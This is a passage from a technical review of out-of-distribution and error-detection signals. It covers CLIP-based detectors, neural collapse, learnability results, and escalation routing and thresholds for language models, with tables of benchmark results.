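Adding γ to every logit raises both the maximum logit and the negative energy by γ. The next table shows this for two invented images and three classes. In the middle row, each of image A's logits is 3 higher.

| Image | Logits | Level | Sharpness | MCM | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 | 5.09 |
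| A, plus 3 | 8, 5, 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.91 | 8.09 |
| B | 8, 7, 7 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 8.55 |

MCM gives A a higher familiarity score than B, while the maximum logit and the negative energy give B the higher score. Which order is correct depends on which image is actually the familiar one.

CLIP's similarities are so close together that simple approximations of the scores are almost exact. With K classes and a constant T that divides the logits, MCM is roughly 1/K + sharpness/(KT). The negative energy, with T = 1, is roughly log K plus the mean logit plus half the variance of the logits. It therefore mostly follows the average match with all the class names, whereas the maximum logit follows the best match. The table shows how much these differences matter in De la Jara and colleagues' tests, with FPR95 in percent (lower is better).

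| ID dataset | MCM | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 61 | 75 | 97 |
| Caltech-101 (everyday objects) | 27 | 34 | 95 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 40 | 16 |

On CUB-200, the level separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, probably because a photograph of a bird matches many bird names well, so no single name stands out, while other photographs match all of them poorly. On ImageNet, a familiar image tends to match one of 1,000 varied names much better than the rest, and many unfamiliar images have no such clear match, so sharpness is more useful. When the familiar images are satellite images or line drawings, they match none of their class names sharply. MCM then does slightly worse than guessing, which would give an FPR95 of 95%. Energy does much better, although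 differences in style may again help.

The number of class names also affects the ranking. When De la Jara and colleagues tested the detectors on growing subsets of the ImageNet classes, using the same unfamiliar images throughout, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as classes were added. With more names, an unfamiliar image has more chances to match one by accident. But Hendrycks and colleagues found the maximum logit almost 10 points ahead of MSP for an ordinary classifier with 365 scene classes, so the ranking must also depend on how a model produces its logits.

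NegLabel uses another kind of information, extra words taken from WordNet. Compared with MCM, it lowers FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raises it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points on the digits of MNIST. NegLabel is supposed to pick words that suit the ID dataset, but at least 89.5% of the words it chose for other datasets were also in its ImageNet list. Names of objects and animals help to recognise an unfamiliar photograph but are little help in telling digits from other images.

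### Does this explanation predict new results?

De la Jara and colleagues sorted datasets into those that favour level and those that favour sharpness after seeing how the detectors did on them, so a team can't use these labels to choose a signal for a new dataset. The algebra, however, can be tested. If MCM lacks information about the level, adding the level should help it more than adding another measure of sharpness.

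To test this, they converted each signal to its percentile among familiar images and used the lowest percentile as the combined signal, so one suspiciously low percentile is enough to reject an image. They averaged FPR95 over five benchmarks, with related benchmarks sharing one weight.

| Signal | Mean FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| MCM alone | 42.6 |
| MCM and level | 32.0 |
| MCM and sharpness | 37.5 |
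| MCM, level and sharpness | 30.5 |
| MCM and entropy | 47.2 |
| MCM and random noise | 54.1 |

The level helped most, as predicted. Noise and entropy made the result worse, so the gain does not come merely from having a second reason to reject images. Sharpness also helped, probably because the version tested here uses information from separate parts of the image, which MCM does not use.

De la Jara and colleagues developed the combined signal on smaller samples of the same five benchmarks, then fixed every setting and applied it to SigLIP2 and PE-Core. Mean FPR95 fell by 14.3 points for SigLIP2 and 8.6 points for PE-Core, but FPR95 rose on five of the ten model-benchmark combinations, including both ImageNet benchmarks with SigLIP2. When they used the maximum logit in place of MCM, mean FPR95 for SigLIP2 rose from 28.8% to 30.3%. A milder version did better, but they designed it after seeing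 these failures, so its results are not an independent test. Level and sharpness thus predict that MCM will improve on average on new models, but not which benchmarks will improve.

### The geometry of the trained model

The arrangement of the features that an ordinary classifier learns may also favour some signals over others. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied this with 22 signals and two main architectures. They trained VGG-13, a convolutional network, from scratch with three different methods, and they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. The table lists the signals that were most often in the top group.

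| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | GEN, MSP, learned confidence | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No single family |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

On VGG-13, the best signals for detecting errors are computed from the softmax probabilities, and the best for detecting near-OOD inputs are computed from the raw logits. For larger shifts, the best signals are geometric ones such as NNGuide, which uses an input's nearest neighbours in the training data. On the transformer, most of the best methods for larger shifts measure how badly the main directions of the training features reproduce an input's features. Residual does this directly, and the kernel PCA version first transforms the features. The exception is pNML, which estimates how easily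 the network could learn any label for the input.

A benchmark that grouped datasets more coarsely would have hidden some of these changes. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight signals tie for first place when the mid-OOD and far-OOD datasets are combined into one group. When the groups are separate, one signal leads for mid-OOD and two others lead for far-OOD.

The two networks differ in both pretraining and architecture, so the table cannot show which of these matters. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating pretraining. For each of three ID datasets, it compared two networks with similar architectures and similar accuracy. One was pretrained on a large general collection and then fine-tuned, and the other was trained only on the ID dataset. KNN, Mahalanobis and the paper's own method, which checks whether an input's gradients resemble those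 of the training classes, did best on the pretrained networks. Energy and ODIN ranked closer to the top on the networks without pretraining. Pretraining therefore probably explains part of the difference between VGG-13 and the transformer, although this evidence comes from only three pairs of networks.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe the geometry in terms of neural collapse, a pattern that often appears in the last layer of a well-trained classifier. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means move to equal distances and angles from one another, and the classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean. The classifier then in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. One of their eight measures is

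Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. The value is 0 when every feature equals its class mean. Another measure is the mismatch between the weights and the class means. It averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13, depending on the dataset, and between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformer, which was therefore much less collapsed.

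This mismatch can make CTM, which depends on the angle between the features and the weights, fail while a distance signal still works. As a hypothetical example, suppose all features have length 1, the features of one class's familiar inputs all equal their class mean, and an unfamiliar input's features lie 30° from the weights.

| | Weights aligned with the mean | Weights 40° from the mean |
|---|---|---|
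| Cosine with the weights, familiar input | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Cosine with the weights, unfamiliar input | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Distance to the class mean, familiar input | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the class mean, unfamiliar input | 0.52 | 1.15 |

In the right-hand column, the mean and the unfamiliar input are on opposite sides of the weights. CTM now rates the unfamiliar input as more familiar than the familiar one, while the distance to the class mean still orders them correctly. This agrees with the experiments, where CTM did well on the strongly collapsed VGG-13 but rarely led on the transformer.

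### Correlation or cause?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that networks that are similar in collapse tend to have similar rankings of the signals. For every pair of trained networks, they measured how much the two differed in collapse and how much their rankings differed. The correlation between these differences was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three ways of training VGG-13, and 0.70 for the transformer (p ≤ 0.002 in each case).

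A third factor could produce the same correlation. For example, an easy dataset might lead to both strong collapse and high accuracy, and accuracy can change a ranking. After the researchers controlled for performance on familiar data, the correlations were still between 0.32 and 0.59. When they also controlled for the ID dataset, the link was still significant in three of the four groups. These controls make it less likely that the correlation is just a side effect of accuracy, but other differences between the networks could still explain it.

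Experiments that change the features themselves provide better evidence of a cause. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier removed the minor directions of variation from the features and recomputed the signals on the same networks. This improved Mahalanobis in 50 of 64 comparisons on VGG-13. A version that keeps different directions for each predicted class made CTM worse on VGG-13 but improved GradNorm in 25 of 32 comparisons on the transformer. Scaling all features to the same length improved Mahalanobis in 93% of cases on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer. Feature geometry clearly affects how well signals perform, and it affects some signals more than others.

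None of this shows that collapse during training causes the order of the signals. Testing this would require training otherwise similar networks to different degrees of collapse and checking whether the leading signals change as expected, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier acknowledge. They used the measures to predict good signals for networks they had not yet tested. The predictions worked for another convolutional network, but for ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers they were about as good as random shortlists of the same size.

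### Could one detector win everywhere?

No detector can be best for every possible kind of unfamiliar input, and a one-dimensional example shows why. Li and colleagues use familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The table adds a second case, in which the unfamiliar inputs have mean −2, and gives the AUROC of three signals in both cases.

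| Signal | Unfamiliar inputs around 2 | Unfamiliar inputs around −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to 0 is more familiar | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Lower is more familiar | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Higher is more familiar | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The first signal comes from a perfect model of the familiar data, but a cruder signal beats it in each case. The best order in one case is the exact reverse of the best order in the other. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no amount of them would be enough for a team to know which signal to choose.

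In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this problem can be avoided. They call detection learnable for a collection of ID and OOD distribution pairs if some algorithm that trains only on ID data gets as close as desired to the best possible result for every pair, given enough data. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that detection is not learnable if the collection includes all distributions, whether performance is measured by error rate or AUROC. The main obstacle is overlap, as in the example above, where the same value can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar input. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work universally, and that different settings need different algorithms.

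*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be unlearnable even when no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar. Infinitely many boundaries between the two groups fit any finite set of training examples, and some of these boundaries run arbitrarily close to the examples.

Detection becomes learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. The detector can accept any input within τ of a familiar example, since it cannot be unfamiliar, and reject everything else. As the training set grows, the accepted region comes to cover almost all familiar inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the number of examples needed has a fixed limit if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size. Detection is also learnable, with a different procedure, when the distributions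 are smooth and do not overlap.

The rule for separated groups is a nearest-neighbour detector, which helps explain the results on the toy datasets. Distance works perfectly on the first, where the gap of about 12 units is far larger than the spacing between training examples. It fails on the second, where the gap is smaller than much of that spacing.

These theorems cover collections of distributions, including many that no team will ever encounter. A detector can be the best possible within a narrower range, such as slides from new scanners, and still fail on some artificial distribution. Seleznova and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by asking only whether an input lies outside the region that familiar data can occupy. The ideal detector for that question does not depend on the unfamiliar inputs, but a team must still estimate the region's edge from limited examples.

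The detector's features must also preserve this separation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and their features largely overlapped, even though the animals look different to a person. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

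## Does a good benchmark score show that a signal will work for escalation?

A good error-detection score shows that a signal finds the first model's errors. That isn't enough to show that the signal will work for escalation, because escalating an error helps only if the larger model or person who receives the case gets it right. Whether escalation is worthwhile also depends on the resources the signal requires and on whether its threshold still suits the data in use.

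### When is a confidence threshold the right rule?

Researchers call a system a cascade if a cheap model answers first and passes some cases to a more expensive one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for such a system. Let a₁(x) and a₂(x) be the chances that the small and the large model are right on input x, and let c be the cost of calling the large model, in units of one error. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − a₁(x), and escalating has an expected loss of 1 − a₂(x) + c. Escalation is therefore better when

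a₂(x) − a₁(x) > c

A confidence threshold uses only a₁. It does as well as the best rule if sorting the inputs by a₁ gives the same order as sorting them by a₁ − a₂, as happens when the large model is equally accurate on every input. Otherwise it can escalate the wrong inputs. Suppose the small model has a 40% chance of being right on question A and a 60% chance on question B, while the large model has 45% and 95%. A confidence threshold escalates A first, which raises the chance of a right answer by 5 points, although escalating B would raise it by 35.

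Jitkrittum and colleagues tested escalation to a large model that had trained on all of ImageNet's dog photographs but only 2% or 4% of the other training images. A threshold on the small model's confidence did clearly worse than a rule that also used the large model's confidence, because the threshold sent non-dog images to a model that specialized in dogs. The two rules did about equally well when the large model had trained on all the images. The confidence threshold also did poorly when some classes had random labels, because it escalated images that neither model could classify better than chance.

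A small network that learned to use the first model's probabilities to predict the gain did better in these settings, but it could overfit when the large model's advantage was hard to predict.

A ranking for error detection suits the hospital's purpose if its pathologists are nearly always right, but less well if they also struggle with the slides the classifier gets wrong.

### Three targets for one signal

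Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested whether semantic entropy can decide which questions a small language model should pass to a large one. They computed it from ten of the small model's answers per question, clustering only the short final answers, and scored it against three targets:

- *Small-model error*: the small model is wrong.
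- *Useful escalation*: the small model is wrong and the large one is right.
- *Large-model success*: the large model is right.

Useful escalation is most frequent at middling difficulty, as this simplified table shows.

| Difficulty | Small model | Large model | Does escalation help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | right | right | no |
| Middling | wrong | right | yes |
| High | wrong | wrong | no |

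A signal that rises steadily with difficulty ranks the hardest questions first for escalation, but escalating them achieves nothing because the large model gets them wrong too. The small model's answers may disagree just as much on these questions as on ones the large model would solve.

The next table gives AUROCs for two benchmarks. One is a set of 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, which Pishehvar and colleagues ran twice. The other is a sample of 250 GSM8K problems, with Gemma 3 models of 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. For the third target, the AUROC measures how well each signal predicts the large model's failure, because high entropy suggests that failure is more likely.

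| Target | Signal | Synthetic, run 1 | Synthetic, run 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-model error | Semantic entropy | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| | Difficulty | 0.839 | 0.830 | 0.649 |
| | Token confidence | 0.431 | 0.433 | 0.647 |
| Useful escalation | Semantic entropy | 0.613 | 0.666 | 0.734 |
| | Difficulty | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.522 |
| | Token confidence | 0.413 | 0.381 | 0.648 |
| Large-model failure | Semantic entropy | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.639 |
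| | Difficulty | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.633 |

On the same questions and answers, entropy's AUROC falls by 0.14 to 0.22 when the target changes from whether the small model is wrong to whether escalation is useful. If a paper reports only "AUROC for escalation", the number could refer to either target.

The targets are easy to confuse. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of when to use a more expensive model on texts in African languages, describes this mistake in its initial design, which measured how much the expensive model raised the probability of the correct label. That measure is sensitive for studying correlations, but it is the wrong target for training a router, the component that decides which model answers.

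### Does the signal add anything to difficulty?

The difficulty score for the synthetic problems is the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations, which a simple text-matching rule can calculate from the question. It finds the small model's errors about as well as entropy does. Without this comparison, entropy's scores of 0.830 and 0.867 in the two runs would have looked like strong evidence for using it. Entropy was 0.009 behind the difficulty score in one run and 0.037 ahead in the other, and its own score changed by 0.037 between runs only because the small model's answers were sampled again.

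On GSM8K, difficulty is the number of calculation lines in the reference solution. Entropy beats this score by 0.22, even though a deployed system would not have the reference solution. The 95% intervals do not overlap, at 0.820 to 0.915 for entropy and 0.584 to 0.712 for difficulty. A separate sample of 150 problems gave similar results, with 0.863 for entropy and 0.621 for difficulty. Entropy therefore adds information beyond the number of steps. However, a line count is a crude measure of difficulty, and a better estimate might close some of the gap.

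Token confidence, here the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, is above chance on GSM8K but below chance in all four synthetic measurements, although each of those four intervals includes 0.5. In a pilot with only 15 synthetic problems, it had scored 0.857 for small-model errors. Pishehvar and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that harder arithmetic leads to longer reasoning with more predictable words, which raises the average log-probability when the answer is least reliable.

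They also tried a cheaper method that looks up similar past questions and uses their recorded outcomes. Its AUROC for predicting whether the large model would succeed was 0.908 on synthetic arithmetic and 0.518 on GSM8K. They had predicted this drop before running GSM8K. On the synthetic problems, a question's difficulty could be predicted almost perfectly from its nearest neighbours (rank correlation 0.98), so the method was in effect looking up difficulty. On GSM8K, that correlation was 0.23. The tests used only 60 and 100 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

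### How much can a router gain?

A router can improve on the large model's accuracy only through questions that the small model gets right and the large one gets wrong. The 96 synthetic questions included two of these, so even a perfect router could gain no more than 2.1 percentage points. The 250 GSM8K questions included 22, for a maximum gain of 8.8 points. A preliminary check on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, found none. Both models were wrong on 72% of those questions, so Pishehvar and colleagues dropped the benchmark.

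This check covers accuracy but not savings. On the synthetic problems, a perfect router would have been slightly more accurate than the large model while escalating less than a third of the questions. A benchmark with a small margin can still be useful to a team that mainly wants to cut costs.

A real router should at least beat random escalation of the same share of questions. The table shows the result on GSM8K.

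| Share escalated | Accuracy, chosen by entropy | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 29% | 46.8% | 40.5% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 77% | 51.6% | 46.0% |
| 100% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

The published rates for the 56% row imply that the router escalated 141 questions. The large model corrected 45 wrong answers and replaced 6 right ones with wrong ones. Both models were right on 13 questions and wrong on the other 77. Entropy caught 45 of the 50 errors that the large model could correct, but more than half of the escalated questions were ones that both models got wrong.

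The router also answered 11 more questions correctly than the large model alone. It kept 16 right answers that the large model would have got wrong, but it also kept 5 wrong answers that the large model would have corrected. The lead is about 2.4 standard errors, but the 56% share was the best of several tested on the same data.

The large model's accuracy of 48.4% is also low for school mathematics. Pishehvar and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. If the large model had been right almost every time, predicting small-model error would have been nearly the same as predicting useful escalation, and there would have been almost no room to beat the large model's accuracy.

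Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula that connects AUROC to the gain from escalation. For two models, the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

gain = p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of the small and the large model, and A₁ and A₂ are the signal's AUROCs for separating each model's right answers from its wrong ones. A signal that tracks difficulty tends to increase both terms, and the formula subtracts the second from the first. For entropy on GSM8K, the formula gives 0.087 − 0.035, a gain of about 5 points.

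For the synthetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues report 3 to 4 points for entropy and only 1 to 1.5 for the difficulty rule. The two are equally good at finding the small model's errors, but the difficulty rule is better at predicting the large model's failures, so it escalates more questions that the large model can't answer either. Their conclusion that entropy adds nothing to routing decisions beyond what the difficulty rule already provides may therefore be too strong. With 96 questions, however, the difference between the two could be due to chance.

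Bouchard also compared nine signals on five benchmarks, using a pool of eight language models. Two signals were trained on the same numerical representation of the question and answer, one to predict whether the current model was right and the other to predict how much the next model would improve on it. The table shows how many points of accuracy a two-model cascade gained over the best single model at the same budget.

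| Benchmark | Trained on correctness | Trained on improvement | Best of nine signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.2 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 4.7 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Training on the improvement helped on four of the five benchmarks, but the best signal still depended on the benchmark. The signal that came first on three benchmarks came last on MMLU. A regression that predicts the improvement from token probabilities was more consistent, and was never more than 0.9 points behind the best signal.

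### What does the signal cost?

The samples for semantic entropy add a cost to every question, including those the router does not escalate. Let k be the number of samples, r the share of questions escalated, and γ the cost of one large-model answer, measured in small-model answers. Routing costs k + rγ per question and always using the large model costs γ. Routing is therefore cheaper only if

γ > k / (1 − r)

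If the small model generates ten answers per question and 30% of questions are escalated, routing saves money only when the large model costs more than 10/0.7 = 14.3 times as much per answer as the small one. In the GSM8K pair, the large model is about 12 times the size of the small one. If cost is proportional to size, and one small-model answer costs one unit, routing costs 10 + 0.3 · 12 = 13.6 units per question, compared with 12 for using the large model every time. The most accurate setting escalates 56% of questions and costs 16.7 units, 39% more than using the large model alone. Real prices also depend on hardware and on how the provider batches requests, so a team should use its own figures.

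Pishehvar and colleagues call their comparison with random escalation cost-matched, but it matches only the escalation rate. The entropy router needs ten answers per question and a random router does not, so at a 56% escalation rate the random router would cost less than half as much.

Taking fewer samples solved much of the problem. Entropy's AUROC for small-model errors was 0.865 with five answers and 0.862 with ten in the same experiment. With five answers, a combination of entropy and token confidence reached 50.8% accuracy at a cost of 9.8 units, so it cost less than the large model and was slightly more accurate. With three answers, entropy's AUROC fell to 0.791. Token confidence then overtook entropy on useful escalation, 0.658 to 0.630, although a gap that small could be chance.

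The sampling cost matters much less when a person receives the escalated cases. A pathologist's time costs far more than ten runs of a classifier, so the hospital would easily meet the break-even condition.

These semantic entropy results come from two benchmarks and very few model pairs, all from the Gemma family. The positive result comes from a single pair on GSM8K.

### When does withholding more outputs stop helping?

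A stricter threshold can make the released outputs less accurate, as the first risk-coverage table showed. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for avoiding this. For any two thresholds a < b, the outputs with a signal between a and b must be no more accurate, on average, than those at or above b. Raising the threshold from a to b removes only the outputs in between, so it lowers accuracy exactly when those outputs are more accurate, on average, than the ones that remain. This can happen even when the signal has a high AUROC.

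Doku tested the condition on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, using two signals. The first was the number of ratings available for the film. In the test on later ratings, it was the number available for the film or the user, whichever had fewer. The second signal was the disagreement among five models. The table gives the typical error of the predicted ratings (root mean square error, lower is better).

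| Share withheld | New users, rating counts | Later ratings, rating counts | Later ratings, model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users, withholding more predictions kept reducing the error. For later ratings, withholding up to 10% of predictions reduced the error, but withholding more made it larger than withholding none. Doku's explanation is that counts measure missing data, the main problem with new users, but not whether tastes have changed. Model disagreement worked better, although the error also rose slightly at one step. The differences are small, and the evidence of failure comes from one dataset.

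### Why can a threshold fail when the ranking holds?

A shift can make a fixed threshold perform worse without changing AUROC. Suppose a threshold releases 90% of a model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If the model is right on 90 of 100 inputs, the threshold releases 81 right answers and 3 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.6%. Suppose a shift then lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, but the signal separates right from wrong answers exactly as before, so AUROC stays the same. The same threshold now releases 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, an error rate of 18%. A shift can also raise or lower all the signal's values together, which preserves their order but changes how many answers pass the threshold.

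In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that two signals can rank errors almost equally well and still differ greatly in how reliably their thresholds limit errors on shifted data. They used language models that pick from a list of options, such as the possible purposes of a customer's message. They set each threshold to keep the error rate below 10% on calibration data, then applied it to nine shifted datasets with three training runs each. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, MSP had an AURC of 0.2287 and a learned score had 0.2280. The error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests with MSP's threshold and in 5 with the learned score's.

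A likely reason is that the same top probability means different things with 4 options and with 77, and the learned score takes the number of options into account. The learned score also released slightly fewer outputs (38% compared with 43%), which may explain part of the difference. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the counts were closer (5 and 3).

A change in the mix of inputs can break an error limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a 10% error limit on science questions, a third of which were hard. When they raised the share of hard questions to half, one model's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Using the signal itself to decide which questions were hard exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's scores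 instead, the figure was 31%.

A new prompt can have a similar effect. When Salem and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step, the old threshold let through 20.3% errors. Resetting the threshold using answers to the new prompt reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

Thresholds do sometimes transfer to new datasets. *CARE* (2026), which checks medical summaries for omissions, moved thresholds between datasets in 20 combinations, and 19 stayed within the 15% limit. The thresholds started well below the limit, which left room for the shift but made them inefficient. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers, and they kept roughly the intended error rate on another.

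The workload for people can change even if the model's error rate doesn't. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered questions about videos using 18 frames and then 6. With the same threshold, the error rate was about 9% in both cases, but the share of questions answered fell from 64% to 54%. If people handled the remaining questions, they would have over a quarter more to answer.

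In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026) tested a model that turns requests into commands for network switches, using four kinds of additional information. Disagreement among sampled commands ranked risky outputs better than chance in all four cases, but with 30 samples the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from about 0.27 to 0.59. They recommend using this disagreement to choose which commands a person should review, and say that a fixed threshold for automatic deployment needs further work.

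## How can a signal be chosen for a particular deployment?

The most reliable way to choose a signal is to test a few candidates on labelled cases from the deployment. A few hundred cases are often enough to rule out signals that fail badly, though not to find the best of several good ones. Teams without labels have weaker options. They can predict which signal will work well from past results or from the model's features, or combine several signals so that the choice matters less.

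### Without deployment data

*MetaOOD* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) chooses a detector based on how similar the new datasets are to past ones. A language model turns short text descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers. A regression model then learns from these numbers and past benchmark results to predict how well each detector will do on a given pair of ID and OOD datasets. For a new pair, the team writes the descriptions and picks the detector with the highest predicted score within seconds.

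MetaOOD chose among 11 detectors on 24 test pairs, and its choices had a better average rank than those of 11 other rules. One of those rules always picks the detector with the best average on the past datasets. MetaOOD beat it with a p-value of 0.018, but this was one of 11 comparisons, and the lead is not significant after Holm's correction. The 24 pairs also share only three ID datasets. GPT-4o mini, given the same descriptions as MetaOOD, consistently picked OpenMax, which took almost no effort and placed it among the top three rules.

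As Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on similar datasets being in the past record, and it cannot report that none is similar enough. A record of everyday photographs would give the hospital little basis for choosing a detector for tissue slides. The hospital would also have to describe the unfamiliar slides before seeing any.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier need only the trained network and its training data to choose signals for a deployment. They compute eight measures of neural collapse and use logistic regressions to estimate each signal's chance of being in the top group. They then shortlist the signals with an estimated chance of at least 50%. They fitted the regressions on VGG-13 networks and applied them to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The shortlists cut regret by 55 to 80% compared with CTM, the best fixed signal.

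However, each shortlist contains about eight of the 22 signals, and its regret is calculated from only the best one, which a team without labels can't identify. A random shortlist of the same size has the same advantage, so it is a fairer comparison. The table gives mean regret in AUGRC, multiplied by 1,000.

| Network and shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Best fixed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
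| ResNet-18, near-OOD | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| ResNet-18, mid-OOD | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| ResNet-18, far-OOD | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |
| Fine-tuned transformer, near-OOD | 1.44 | 1.30 | 5.85 |
| Fine-tuned transformer, mid-OOD | 4.04 | 3.22 | 3.67 |
| Fine-tuned transformer, far-OOD | 3.43 | 1.03 | 5.90 |

On ResNet-18, random shortlists alone achieve 54 to 81% of the reduction in regret. On the transformers, random shortlists do better than the predicted ones, and on 47 ImageNet models the two perform about equally well. The regressions had learned which signals work best on VGG-13, but different signals work best on transformers. For example, fDBD appeared in 72% of the transformer shortlists, while the kernel PCA reconstruction error, which was the best signal in 22% of the tests, appeared in only 28%. Training the regressions on other transformers did not solve the problem. The method can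 therefore narrow down the candidates for a convolutional network much like those in the record, but a team with another kind of model might as well choose its shortlist at random.

Many detectors also have settings, which researchers usually tune on a set of OOD images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, show that the choice of images can change the detectors' ranking. They propose making the tuning set from the training data. A team removes some classes at random, retrains the network without them, and treats their images as OOD. It repeats this with other classes and picks the settings with the best average AUROC.

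The benefit of tuning on held-out classes was clearest for detectors with several settings. VRA and PLF, which reshape a network's activations, have three and seven settings, respectively. Compared with tuning on random noise or adversarial images, tuning on held-out classes gave each detector its best AUROC on 10 of 12 tests with CIFAR data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, VRA scored 86.2% after tuning on held-out classes, 85.7% with adversarial images and 71.8% with noise. For ASH, which has one setting, adversarial images worked best on five of six CIFAR-10 tests and on all five ImageNet-200 tests.

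The choice of tuning data can also change how detectors rank. With the tuning images supplied by *OpenOOD v1.5*, PLF scores 89.7% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 and ranks second of five detectors. With held-out classes used for tuning instead, it scores 86.8% and ranks fourth, less than a point behind second place. KNN ranks first both times.

The method needs many training runs. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 alone. The hospital could use a smaller version to compare signals as well as settings. It would retrain its classifier without one type of cell and check which signals flag slides of that type. This would test how well the signals detect new cell types but not new scanners, because the held-out slides come from the same scanners as the rest.

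### Combining signals with unlabelled data

A team with unlabelled familiar inputs can combine several signals. For example, the Complementary Evidence Guard, by De la Jara and colleagues, combines the percentiles of a detector's score, the level and the sharpness. It needs 1,000 unlabelled familiar images to compute the percentiles and another 1,000 to set the threshold. On their five main benchmarks with CLIP, it lowered mean FPR95 by 12 points for MCM and 9 points for GL-MCM.

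The guard also makes the choice of detector matter less. The mean FPR95 of five detectors ranged from 38.1% for GL-MCM to 68.0% for energy without the guard, and from 28.8% to 32.1% with it. With the guard, choosing the worst detector instead of the best would raise mean FPR95 by only 3.3 points.

But combining signals can make results worse, because one poor signal can reject images that a good signal would rightly accept. Suppose a team wants to accept 95% of familiar images and adds a second signal that is pure noise. If both signals use the same percentile as their threshold, each can reject only about 2.5% of familiar images, since 0.975² is about 0.95. The useful signal then needs a looser threshold than it would alone, so it accepts more unfamiliar images. This would explain why adding noise made MCM worse. The guard made results worse in 4 of 65 combinations of detector and dataset,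 which De la Jara and colleagues attribute to one noisy component overriding a strong detector.

Simple averaging has a similar weakness. When Qin and colleagues averaged the scores of all 11 detectors, the combined score did poorly, probably because some detectors did badly on many datasets.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) treats several signals as one vector. It uses unlabelled familiar inputs to learn a map from these vectors to a simple reference distribution. The map comes from optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. An input's uncertainty is the distance between its mapped vector and the reference's centre.

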